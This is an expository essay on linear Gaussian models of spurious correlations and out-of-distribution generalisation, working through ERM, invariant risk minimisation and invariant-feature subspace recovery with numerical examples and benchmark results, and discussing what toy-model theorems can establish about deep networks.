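# Linear Gaussian Models as Tests of Out-of-Distribution Generalisation: What They Capture and Miss About Deep Networks

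## The Gaussian model of distribution shift

A distribution shift occurs when the data a machine learning system is used on differ statistically from the data it was trained on, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a wildlife camera moves from a forest to a beach. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is performance on data from the shifted distribution. Deep networks, the many-layered models behind current image and language systems, often do well on new data from the training distribution and much worse after a shift. There is no short formula for what a deep network will learn from a given dataset, so theorists often study a much smaller model, in which the features are Gaussian (they follow the bell curve) and the predictor is a weighted sum of them. A table of the normal distribution is then enough to calculate the accuracy before and after a shift.

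### Environments, and what ordinary training does with them

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019), which proposed the training method of that name, uses an example about cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network trained on them can do well by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on pasture in one and 90% in the other. Each country is an environment, meaning a data source that shares some statistical relations with the others but not all. The animal's shape is a core feature because its relation to the label is the same in every environment. The background is a spurious feature because its relation to the label, though predictive in training, can change or reverse.

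Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It pools the data from all environments and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss, where the loss is a numerical penalty for bad predictions. ERM does not discourage the predictor from using the background, since pasture does predict cows in the pooled photographs. Arjovsky and colleagues instead aim to minimise the highest expected loss over all environments, including ones that nobody has sampled yet.

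Worst-group accuracy is a related measure that needs only one dataset. It is the lowest accuracy across groups defined by label and spurious attribute (cows on pasture, cows elsewhere, camels in desert, camels elsewhere). It can be far below average accuracy. If 90% of each animal's photographs have the usual background, a classifier that uses only the background scores 90% on average and 0% on the worst group.

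### The model and its formula

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, reduce this situation to a few lines. The label y is +1 or −1. The features come in two blocks, each a list of one or more numbers, and in environment e they are distributed as follows:

core block: Gaussian with mean yμ_c

spurious block: Gaussian with mean yμ_e

The vector μ_c is the same in every environment, while μ_e depends on the environment, and the spread of the spurious block may vary too. Rosenfeld and colleagues let the two labels have unequal frequencies, but equal frequencies keep the algebra short. They also assume unlimited data from each training environment, so any failure comes from the training objective rather than a small sample.

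In their version, the learner receives a function of the two blocks, not necessarily the blocks themselves. If that function is an invertible linear map A, the mixing doesn't limit a linear predictor, because the weights (Aᵀ)⁻¹w on the mixed features give the same score as w on the unmixed ones.

To see why the model is solvable, stack the blocks into one vector x with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ (the table of the features' variances and covariances). A linear predictor computes the score w·x and guesses +1 if the score is positive, −1 otherwise. The guess is right exactly when y(w·x) is positive. A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian features is itself Gaussian, so y(w·x) follows a bell curve with mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw. The accuracy is the share of that curve above zero:

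accuracy(w) = Φ( w·μ / √(wᵀΣw) )

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84.1% and Φ(2) is 97.7%. Only the direction of w matters, so doubling every weight changes nothing.

The best direction follows in one step. Write u = Σ^½w and v = Σ^−½μ. The fraction inside Φ becomes u·v/‖u‖, which is the length of v times the cosine of the angle between u and v. It is largest when the two are parallel, and that means

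w proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, with accuracy Φ( √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ) ).

When the features are uncorrelated, each one's weight is its mean divided by its variance. This classifier is the linear discriminant, which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher in the 1930s. *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions* (Fang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) gives the error formula for any linear rule on two Gaussian classes with a common covariance.

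ERM finds this direction if it has enough data from one environment. The logistic loss, the usual choice for classification, gives the weights 2Σ⁻¹μ, because the log-odds of the label are exactly 2μᵀΣ⁻¹x. Squared loss gives Σ⁻¹μ/(1 + μᵀΣ⁻¹μ), a shorter vector that points the same way. Putting these weights and the new environment's mean into the accuracy formula gives the accuracy after a shift.

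### A worked example

In a simple example, one core feature has mean 1 and one spurious feature has mean 2. They are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so Σ is the identity matrix. The spurious feature is the better predictor in training, and ERM learns weights proportional to (1, 2).

In the training environment, w·μ is 1×1 + 2×2 = 5 and √(wᵀΣw) is √5, so the accuracy is Φ(5/√5) = Φ(2.24), or 98.7%. If the spurious mean falls to 0, the numerator drops to 1 and the accuracy to Φ(0.45), or 67.3%. If the spurious mean reverses to −2, the numerator is 1 − 4 = −3 and the accuracy is Φ(−1.34), or 9.0%. The invariant predictor, which is the best predictor that uses only core features, has weights (1, 0), and its accuracy is Φ(1), or 84.1%, for any value of the spurious mean.

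| Spurious mean at test | ERM, weights (1, 2) | Invariant predictor, weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (as in training) | 98.7% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 67.3% | 84.1% |
| −2 | 9.0% | 84.1% |

People tend to find the middle row odd. The spurious feature carries no information there, but ERM still gives it a weight of 2, which adds noise with twice the standard deviation of the core feature's noise.

The ERM solution is the best possible classifier for the training environment, where the invariant predictor is 14.6 percentage points less accurate. Rosenfeld and colleagues carefully distinguish the two for this reason. Which one is preferable depends on future shifts. In this example, ERM is more accurate than the invariant predictor in any environment whose spurious mean is above about 0.62, but does worse than a coin flip once the mean is below −0.5.

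If the aim is a guarantee against full reversal, the choice is settled. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, work through the same two means, 1 and 2, in an appendix. For weights (w_c, w_s), the lower of the accuracies at spurious means 2 and −2 is

Φ( (w_c − 2|w_s|) / √(w_c² + w_s²) ).

The worst-case accuracy is at most Φ(1), and it reaches this value only when w_s is zero and w_c is positive. Any weight on the spurious feature, positive or negative, lowers it.

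Adding a second training environment helps somewhat. Suppose the spurious mean is 1 in half of the training data and 3 in the other half. The average is still 2, but the difference between environments raises the spurious feature's variance from 1 to 2, so least squares on the pooled data now gives the two features equal weight. Accuracy at a spurious mean of −2 rises from 9.0% to 24.0%, still far below chance. ERM treats the difference between environments as noise, so it reduces the weight on the spurious feature without removing it.

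The two-feature case is less special than it looks. Suppose the two blocks have any number of features, and that no core feature correlates with a spurious one once the label is fixed. Each block then matters only through a single number, m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ computed within the block. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, call it the block's separability and write the accuracy in each group in terms of it. If the spurious mean at test is t times its training value, ERM scores

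Φ( (m_c + t·m_s) / √(m_c + m_s) )

and the invariant predictor scores Φ(√m_c). Setting m_c = 1, m_s = 4 and t = 1, 0 or −1 gives back the table. A hundred independent spurious features with mean 0.2 and variance 1 also add up to m_s = 4, so many faint clues can do the same damage as one strong one.

### Two variants, and an objection to a word

Much of the literature uses one of two close relatives of this model. The first is a regression problem. Arjovsky and colleagues let the target Y equal X₁ plus noise, and X₂ equal Y plus noise. X₁, a cause of Y, is the core feature, and X₂, an effect of Y, is the spurious one. The environments differ in the amount of noise.

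The second variant, introduced in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), has four groups, defined by the label y and an added attribute a. The attribute is also +1 or −1 and agrees with the label in most training examples. The mean of the core features follows y, and the mean of the spurious features follows a. A shift changes the proportions of the four groups but not the distribution within each group. In the worked example, the weights (1, 2) have an accuracy of 98.7% on the majority groups (a = y) and 9.0% on the minority groups (a = −y), so their worst-group accuracy is 9.0%. Recent papers still use versions with an added block of pure noise features, including *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) and *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege,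 Wouters and colleagues, 2026).

Rosenfeld and colleagues refuse to use the word "spurious" at all. In their model the label sets the mean of the second block, so the label causes those features, and they argue in a footnote that a correlation of that kind is not spurious. Fever is a fair illustration. An infection causes it, and there is nothing accidental about the link, even if the link is weaker in a hospital whose patients have already taken something for it. Rosenfeld and colleagues write "environmental" instead. The objection is correct as a point about causation, but the older word has stuck, and it does little harm so long as it means only that the relation to the label can change. (The equations do not settle the direction of cause for the core features either. As Rosenfeld and colleagues remark, one can read the same model as core features causing the label through a fixed logistic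 rule.)

### The datasets that recur

Researchers often use four datasets to check such models against real networks, and Coloured MNIST is the closest to the basic model. Arjovsky and colleagues took images of handwritten digits, gave 0–4 one label and 5–9 the other, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% at test. A small network trained by ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test.

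The other three use groups instead of environments. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) put all three into their present form in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. To make Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The label is waterbird or landbird, and in the training set 95% of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of landbirds have a land background.

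CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, the spurious attribute is gender, and blond men are rare.

MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. The crowd workers who wrote the sentences tended to use words such as "never" and "nobody" when writing contradictions, so the spurious attribute is the presence of negation. The three labels and two attribute values give six groups.

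| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | ERM, average | ERM, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA hair colour | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 (entailment with negation) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

These are test results for standard networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained until they fitted nearly every training example. The last column depends heavily on how the network is trained. After a single pass over the Waterbirds data, the same kind of network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group.

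Researchers still use these datasets. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), for example, tests on Coloured MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) criticises benchmarks of this type for posing a narrow task and assuming that the groups are known beforehand, which practitioners can seldom do.

Even these tidy datasets are messier than the Gaussian model in two ways, which Sagawa and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper on the four-group variant. First, the synthetic groups differ only in the values of y and a, but one real group may also have noisier labels than another. Second, the variances alone determine which attribute is easier to read from the synthetic data, but in a photograph, recognising the bird may require a more complicated function of the pixels than recognising the background.

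## What a result in a toy model can establish

The Gaussian model is a toy model in the philosophers' sense, which *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) applies to models that are extremely simple and strongly idealised but still refer to some phenomenon in the world. A photograph of a cow does not consist of two Gaussian blocks, but many papers on distribution shift prove a theorem about such blocks and then give advice about deep networks. Whether that step is sound depends on which of five kinds of claim the theorem has to support, because they need very different amounts of evidence.

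### Five kinds of claim

Of the results a toy model can establish, a counterexample to a general guarantee depends least on the model resembling real data. If a method is claimed to work on a broad class of data that includes Gaussian data, one failure on Gaussian data refutes the claim, even if real data such as photographs aren't Gaussian. Linear regression, for example, refutes the belief that more training data never hurts. In *A Toy Model*, a set of lecture notes on neural network training, Grosse fits 50 weights to noisy data and varies the number of training examples from 1 to 200. The test error peaks at 50 examples, so the belief is false as a general rule. This doesn't show how often real networks get worse with more data.

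Failure on a toy problem is a reason to distrust a method on harder problems only if the toy problem is easier in every respect that matters to the method. People often assume this when they treat the toy problem as a necessary test. But a method could fail because of some quirk of the toy problem, such as the scale of one feature, that real networks do not share. The assumption is better supported if methods that failed the toy test have usually failed on natural data too.

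A proof can show that a method finds the invariant predictor if the data satisfy certain assumptions. Before applying this guarantee to a network, researchers have to check that the network's features satisfy those assumptions, or show that small violations only slightly weaken the result.

A quantitative prediction, for example that accuracy will fall to 67.3%, is the most demanding claim because every assumption in the model affects the number. It is also the easiest to check. If the predictions are accurate across many networks and datasets, there is some reason to trust the formula even before anyone knows why its assumptions hold well enough.

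Toy models can also explain how a failure can arise, which is probably their most common use and the easiest to overrate.

### How something could happen and how it does

Reutlinger and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two groups of agents live on a grid, and an agent moves if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours belong to its own group. Segregated neighbourhoods appear after a few rounds, even if all the agents would prefer a mixed city. The model shows that segregation can arise without strongly racist attitudes, but not that Chicago became segregated in this way, since it leaves out income, education and other factors that may have mattered there. Reutlinger and colleagues call this kind of account a how-possibly explanation, as distinct from a how-actually explanation, which has to identify the factors that were really at work.

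They contrast Schelling's model with a model of the Sun and a single planet. That model is also false, because it ignores the other planets, but it is embedded in Newtonian mechanics, a well-confirmed theory that can be used to add the other planets and calculate the correction. Toy models embedded in such a theory can give how-actually explanations, but Schelling's model is not embedded in one.

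The Gaussian model arguably falls on both sides of this line. As a model of a linear classifier on fixed features, it belongs to ordinary statistics, and a statistician who finds that the features are skewed can redo the calculation. As a model of a deep network, it is closer to Schelling's grid, because there is no method yet for adding back what it leaves out. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that the training equations are fully explicit and that researchers can record every weight. But the equations are hard to solve, and natural data have so far been hard to describe simply.

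The worked example, in which ERM's accuracy falls from 98.7% to 9.0%, is therefore a how-possibly explanation when applied to a network. The ERM predictor in the example had unlimited data, an exact optimum and a usable core feature, so this kind of collapse does not require a small sample or a faulty optimiser. But the Waterbirds network with 60.0% worst-group accuracy may have failed for a different reason. It might never have learned a good feature for the bird, or it might have memorised the 56 waterbirds on land. Distinguishing these possibilities requires examining the network itself.

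The philosophy paper *Talk about toy models*, built around a simple model from statistical mechanics, argues that toy models can serve important purposes without representing anything. *Probing Possibilities* likewise argues that they should not be judged primarily by whether they match a particular system. This seems right for toy models used as counterexamples, but not for those used to make quantitative predictions, which are useless if they do not match the system.

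### The linear unit tests

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) provides the plainest testbed for OOD methods, a set of six small problems. Just as programmers use unit tests to check one small part of a program, researchers can use these problems to check methods that look for invariant predictors. By default, each problem has three environments with 10,000 examples each, and every example has five core and five spurious features.

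The first problem is the regression from causes and effects that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, with a different amount of noise in each environment.

In the second, called cows and camels, the background matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of examples in the three environments. The core features determine the label almost perfectly, but Aubin and colleagues multiply them by 0.01. A predictor that relies on them therefore needs very large weights, which gradient descent is slow to reach.

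The third, small invariant margin, is close to the basic Gaussian model. Each core feature has a mean of 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, while the spurious means are drawn anew for each environment from a standard normal distribution. The spurious block's separability, as defined in the previous section, is on average 100 times the core block's.

The other three problems are "scrambled" copies, in which a random rotation mixes all ten features.

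At test time, Aubin and colleagues shuffle the spurious features across examples, which breaks their link to the label but leaves their values intact. This is a harder test than setting the spurious mean to zero. In the worked example, shuffling would leave half the examples with a helpful spurious feature and half with a misleading one, so ERM's accuracy would be the average of 98.7% and 9.0%, about 54%, compared with 67.3% at a spurious mean of zero. Aubin and colleagues also train an "oracle" by running ERM on training data with shuffled spurious features, which gives an upper bound on performance.

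The table gives the test errors, averaged over the three environments, for the oracle, ERM and three methods designed to find invariant predictors. IRMv1 is the practical version of invariant risk minimisation. IGA penalises differences in the loss gradient between environments. ANDMask changes a weight only when its gradient has the same sign in most environments.

| Problem | ERM | IGA | IRMv1 | ANDMask | Oracle |
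|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects (squared error) | 13.4 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| The same, rotated | 13.3 | 17.7 | 11.1 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Cows and camels (share wrong) | 42% | 45% | 45% | 44% | 0% |
| The same, rotated | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| Small invariant margin (share wrong) | 48% | 47% | 49% | 34% | 0% |
| The same, rotated | 48% | 48% | 49% | 47% | 0% |

IRMv1 and ANDMask come near the oracle on the causes-and-effects problem, but no method comes near it on the other problems. Even on that problem, IRMv1's error in the environment with the least noise is 0.20, compared with 0.05 for the oracle.

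The cows-and-camels errors are close to chance, but their exact values suggest that the methods learned only the background. In the first environment, 30% of the animals are cows and 32% of the backgrounds are grass. After shuffling, a classifier that uses only the background is wrong on 0.32 × 0.7 + 0.68 × 0.3 = 43% of examples. The same calculation gives 50% and 42% for the other two environments. Aubin and colleagues report exactly these errors for IRMv1 and IGA, and for all four methods once the features are rotated.

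### What a failure proves

As counterexamples, these results show conclusively that a method designed to find invariant predictors can miss them in a ten-dimensional linear problem with plenty of data. It is less clear why the method fails.

Three environments are too few for the small-margin problem. A predictor that puts weights w on only the five spurious features looks equally good in every environment if w·μ_e has the same value in each. With three environments, that gives three equations in five unknowns, so some solutions make the spurious features look perfectly stable. With six environments, there are more equations than unknowns, and these false solutions disappear. This matches what Aubin and colleagues found when they increased the number of environments, with both IRMv1 and ANDMask approaching the oracle at about six. The oracle's 0% in the table is therefore not a fair target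 for a method that learns from only three environments.

IRMv1 did as well on the rotated features as on the original ones, but ANDMask's performance collapsed. A rotation is an invertible linear map, so the same predictors are still available after it. But ANDMask applies its test to each weight separately, and after the rotation each weight affects a mixture of core and spurious features, so the signs of the gradient no longer separate them. This matters for deep networks because there is no general reason to expect each unit to correspond to one feature.

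The optimiser may also have affected the results. IGA improved drastically on cows and camels when it had more environments, but not on the rotated copy, even though rotation does not affect its penalty. Grosse proves that rotation does not affect gradient descent either. It does affect Adam, which Aubin and colleagues used, because Adam rescales each coordinate separately. Adam was probably compensating for the tiny scale of the core features, which it can do only when they do not share coordinates with other features.

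Aubin and colleagues tried 20 random settings for each method and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data. The spurious features were still predictive in that data, so this procedure favours settings that let the method use these features.

Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), who proposed IGA in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, describe it as competitive on two of three unit tests. Aubin and colleagues found it no better than ERM, except on cows and camels with more environments. These accounts need not conflict, since a method can be competitive with other methods and still perform far worse than the oracle. But if the result depends on what the method is compared with and on the number of environments, failure on one version of a test gives little reason to distrust the method on photographs.

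### What a pass proves

*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) offers two methods that pass the classification tests, given enough environments. The first, ISR-Mean, averages the positive examples in each environment. The core features have the same mean in every environment, so these averages can differ only in spurious directions. ISR-Mean discards the directions in which they differ and fits an ordinary classifier to what remains. This provably finds the invariant predictor in the Gaussian model if there are more environments than spurious dimensions. The second, ISR-Cov, compares covariances instead of means and needs only two environments, as long as the spurious variance differs between them.

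In the experiments, both methods matched the oracle on the small-margin problem when there were more than five environments, whether or not the inputs were rotated. ISR-Cov needed only two environments on a modified version of the problem with unequal spurious variances.

This confirms the theorem, but the theorem hardly needed confirming. The more interesting step was to apply both methods to trained networks, by replacing the final linear layer. For networks trained with ERM, worst-group accuracy changed as follows:

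| Dataset | Original network | With ISR-Mean | With ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| CelebA hair colour | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |

These gains are large, but they were much smaller for networks already trained with a method that targets the worst group. For such networks, ISR-Mean slightly lowered the figure on Waterbirds, from 90.8% to 90.4%.

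The guarantee does not fully account for these results. Wang and colleagues treat each value of the spurious attribute as an environment, so each dataset has only two environments, and the guarantee for ISR-Mean covers only one spurious dimension. A network's representation of "water background" could easily take up more. The model also did not predict which method would do better. ISR-Cov clearly outperformed ISR-Mean on the networks above, but on Waterbirds features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, it raised worst-group accuracy only from 53.0% to 55.8%, while ISR-Mean reached 71.8%. The evidence that the method works on networks comes from experiments on those networks. The theorem suggested that the method was worth trying, which Reutlinger and colleagues would call the heuristic function of a toy model.

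### The argument from toy model to deep network

A conclusion carries over if it also holds for deep networks on natural data, either in direction (accuracy falls) or in size (it falls by as much as the formula gives). An argument that a theorem's conclusion must carry over has five premises:

1. The theorem holds. The proof is correct and covers the case in hand, including the number of environments and examples.
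2. The network's features resemble the model's coordinates. Some directions in its internal representation follow the bird and others the background, and a linear classifier can use either.
3. The distribution of those features is close enough to Gaussian for the formula to apply.
4. The training algorithm behaves as analysed. Many theorems describe the exact minimum of a loss, and real training may stop somewhere else.
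5. Real shifts resemble the modelled shift. The core features keep their relation to the label, and the spurious features change theirs in the way the model allows.

A counterexample requires only a correct theorem and agreement that the refuted guarantee was supposed to cover linear Gaussian data. A how-possibly explanation requires little more. Guarantees and quantitative predictions require every premise on the list to hold at least approximately, which is a much stronger requirement. If each of the last four premises independently has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is about 41%.

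The premises aren't really independent, and if one is false, the conclusion is unproved but may still be true. For example, ISR-Mean helped on Waterbirds whether or not its assumptions held. Experimenting directly on a network avoids the argument, but the result covers only the networks and datasets tested. Extending it to others requires a reason to expect the same result there, and that reason would come from the premises.

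### The record of linear models

The favourable view rests mostly on past successes. Grosse tells students that the first question about any neural network phenomenon is whether it also happens in linear regression. One of his examples is centring a network's inputs. In linear regression, inputs with a mean far from zero make the loss very steep in one direction, which forces gradient descent to take small steps and slows learning in the other directions. Centring removes the steep direction. The inventors of batch normalisation, a standard component that recentres and rescales signals inside a network, used essentially this analysis to explain their method.

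His other case is double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as a model grows. The peak at 50 examples described above is a related effect. When the number of examples is close to the number of weights, fitting them all exactly is only just possible and requires very large weights. Grosse adds that a more general theory would have missed this. The usual analysis of strongly convex losses covers many more models, but it assumes a single best solution, so it cannot predict which of many perfect fits training will reach.

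In *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model*, Vaintrob finds linear regression's record on double descent and scaling "hard to deny", at least for relatively shallow networks, and suggests this is because every small piece of a network's learning is roughly a linear regression. The explanation assumes that the network's computation splits into features that each occupy a few dimensions, that the data vary smoothly within them, that the correct answer is locally close to linear, and that each weight update affects only a small cluster of similar examples. Vaintrob calls this a "hot take" and is not confident in it. Even if it is correct, it helps less with distribution shift than with ordinary generalisation, because a function that is close to linear around the training data need not stay that way where a shift moves the data.

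Simon and colleagues recently compared solvable models of learning to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics. They discuss two ways of simplifying a network. Deep linear networks are linear in the data but not in the weights, and they reproduce real networks' tendency to learn some parts of a task before others. Linearised networks are linear in the weights but not in the data, and theorists can predict their test error accurately. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that linearised networks do not learn new features, so they often seem to need more data than real networks. They also acknowledge that classical theory has relied on highly simplified data. A linear classifier on Gaussian features is simpler than either kind of network because it is linear in both the data and the weights.

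Sceptics question the value of linear regression's successes. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that double descent and several other celebrated puzzles rarely appear in practical applications. They write that double descent is no longer expected once a model has appropriate regularisation (penalties or early stopping that keep it simple), but Grosse says that it still occurs in modern, well-tuned networks. If the sceptics are right, much of linear regression's success has been in explaining something practitioners seldom see.

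That objection has less force against models of distribution shift, because a network that is right on 97.3% of test images but only 60.0% of the worst group is a practical problem. Jeffares and van der Schaar's other complaint, that anyone can fit a story to a failure that is already known, does apply. Their parody "explains" double descent by counting the prime numbers among a network's rounded weights, a count that closely follows the test error but is useless for anything else. A Gaussian model built to reproduce the Waterbirds result gains little support from reproducing it, and gains much more if it also predicts the outcome of an experiment that nobody has run yet.

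## Finding features that are stable across environments

Unlike ERM, which pools the data, the invariant risk minimisation (IRM) of Arjovsky and colleagues uses the record of which environment each example came from to look for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that, in the Gaussian model, this takes more environments than there are spurious dimensions. They expect complex data such as images to come with far fewer environments than that.

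### The rule and its penalised form

IRM splits a predictor into a representation, which turns the input into features, and a classifier, which turns those features into a prediction. A representation is admissible if the same classifier is optimal for it in every training environment. IRM picks the admissible representation with the lowest total loss.

A simple case is the regression problem from the first section, where Y is X₁ plus noise and X₂ is Y plus noise. Let X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance σ², which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the noise in X₂ always has variance 1. Least squares on both features gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1). These weights are 0.09 and 0.91 in one environment but 0.05 and 0.95 in the other, so a representation that keeps both features is not admissible. Keeping only X₂ fails too, with weights of 0.952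 and 0.976. Keeping only X₁ gives a weight of exactly 1 in both environments. (An empty representation is also admissible, because predicting zero is the best anyone can do with no features, but its loss is high.)

The exact rule is hard to apply, since every candidate representation requires a search for the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore turn the condition into a penalty, which gives the practical version, IRMv1. They reduce the classifier to a single number w that multiplies the output of the predictor f, fix it at 1, and measure how fast the loss changes if w moves:

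minimise the sum over environments of R_e(f) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·f) at w = 1)²

Here R_e(f) is the average loss of f in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the usual losses, a slope of zero means no rescaling of the output would lower the loss in that environment. With λ = 0, IRMv1 is the same as ERM.

### Counting environments

Take a spurious block z of d_e features with mean yμ_e, each with variance σ_e² in environment e. A linear representation can compress the block into one number, p·z, where p is a direction of length 1. This number has mean y(p·μ_e) and variance σ_e², so its best logistic weight is 2(p·μ_e)/σ_e². IRM requires only that this weight be the same everywhere, which means that for some constant k

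p·μ_e = k·σ_e² in every training environment.

If the means are linearly independent, a solution always exists with d_e environments or fewer, by the same count of equations and unknowns as for the small-margin problem in the previous section. A representation that keeps the core features and adds p·z is then admissible. IRM selects it over the invariant predictor because its extra information about the label gives it a lower loss.

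For example, suppose two spurious features have variance 1 and means (2, 0) in one training environment and (0, 2) in the other. Each feature is unstable, but the mean along the direction (1, 1)/√2 is √2 in both environments, so the best weight along that direction is 2√2 ≈ 2.83 in both. The table gives the accuracy of the predictor that IRM learns from these two environments when there is also a core feature with mean 1 and variance 1, as in the first section's worked example.

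| Spurious means | Best weight on (1, 1)/√2 | Predictor learned by IRM | Invariant predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), training | 2.83 | 95.8% | 84.1% |
| (0, 2), training | 2.83 | 95.8% | 84.1% |
| (2, −1) | 1.41 | 87.6% | 84.1% |
| (−2, −2) | −5.66 | 4.2% | 84.1% |

ERM learns exactly the same predictor as IRM, even though IRM also uses the environment labels. The two environments differ only along (1, −1), and in the pooled data that direction has the same distribution for both classes, so ERM gives it no weight.

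Adding a third training environment at (2, −1) rules out the direction (1, 1)/√2, because its best weight in that environment is 1.41 instead of 2.83. No other spurious direction is admissible either, so IRM has to use the invariant predictor. This lowers accuracy by 3.5 percentage points in the new environment, but accuracy stays at 84.1% if the means move to (−2, −2).

When all variances are equal, subtracting the first environment's equation from each of the others leaves p·(μ_e − μ₁) = 0. With d_e + 1 environments in general position, the differences between the means span the spurious block, so p must be zero.

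If the variances differ between environments, d_e + 1 environments can be too few, because Rosenfeld and colleagues assume a condition on the variances that cannot hold with exactly that many. Suppose a single spurious feature has mean 2 and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 2.5 and variance 2 in the second. Three times the core feature plus the spurious feature then has mean 5 and variance 10 in the first, and mean 5.5 and variance 11 in the second. Twice the mean divided by the variance is 1 in both, so this mixture is admissible, and its training accuracy of 94% to 95% exceeds the invariant predictor's 84.1%. Adding one more environment generally excludes the mixture. This correction hardly matters when there are hundreds of spurious dimensions.

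Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the threshold in a simulation with three core and six spurious features. The core features alone allowed 71.9% accuracy, while the spurious ones allowed 99.8% in training conditions. With up to six environments, IRM mostly behaved like ERM and failed badly when the spurious means changed sign. With more than six, it came close to the invariant predictor, but training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the penalty strength and learning rate were carefully tuned.

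Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier proved a bound for regression. If the input has d dimensions and the representation keeps r independent features, more than d − r + d/r environments in general position are enough. In the example with two spurious features, d is 3 and r is 1, so the bound requires six environments, although three suffice. The gap is much larger for images. For 10,000 pixels and a representation of 10 features, the bound is 10,990, however few of the dimensions are spurious. An advantage of the bound is that it does not assume Gaussian data. But it gives only a sufficient number, and Arjovsky and colleagues call it pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. Rosenfeld and colleagues also proved that IRM fails below a threshold number of environments.

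### When the observations are not linear

The pixels of a photograph are not a linear function of shape and background. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore also study observations that are any invertible function of the two blocks, and allow the representation to be non-linear too. They prove their most pessimistic result in this setting by constructing a predictor that looks invariant in training but is not.

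The construction places a ball around each training environment's spurious mean, and another around its mirror image for the other label, large enough to hold nearly all of that environment's examples. The representation outputs only the core features inside the balls and all features outside them, where the predictor uses the ERM weights. If the spurious variance is 1 and the balls have radius √(2d_e), the share of training examples outside them is at most exp(−d_e/8), or about four in a million when d_e = 100. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks with the square of this share, so the predictor is nearly optimal.

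In a new environment whose mean is far from all the training means, almost every example lies outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on at least about 97.5% of examples. Extra training environments only add more balls, which doesn't prevent this failure unless there are enough balls to cover the space.

This shows that a low value of the IRMv1 objective does not guarantee an invariant predictor. It does not show that training would find the non-invariant predictor, because the proof does not involve gradient descent. One could attack almost any training objective in the same way, by taking a good predictor and altering it where there are no training examples. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the construction needs environments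 that barely overlap, so that the representation can in effect memorise where the training data lie. A network might do something like this, but the theorem does not establish whether it would.

### Using covariances to need fewer environments

Invariant-feature subspace recovery, in the two versions described in the previous section (ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov), shows that the data can contain enough information to identify the core features even when the number of environments does not exceed the linear threshold of d_e.

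ISR-Mean has the same limit as IRM. In the example with means (2, 0) and (0, 2), the averages of the positive examples differ by (2, −2), so ISR-Mean discards that direction and keeps (1, 1), which fails at test. ISR-Cov compares covariances instead. Suppose the spurious variance is 1 in one environment and 2 in the other. The covariance matrices then differ by 0 for the core feature and by 1 in every spurious direction, so two environments are enough to find them all. Wang and colleagues prove this for any number of spurious dimensions. Both methods avoid IRM's difficult optimisation because they need only an eigenvalue calculation followed by ordinary training.

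However, ISR-Cov depends heavily on the model's assumption that the variances of all the spurious features rise or fall together. On real data, a spurious direction whose variance happened to be the same in both environments would look like a core feature.

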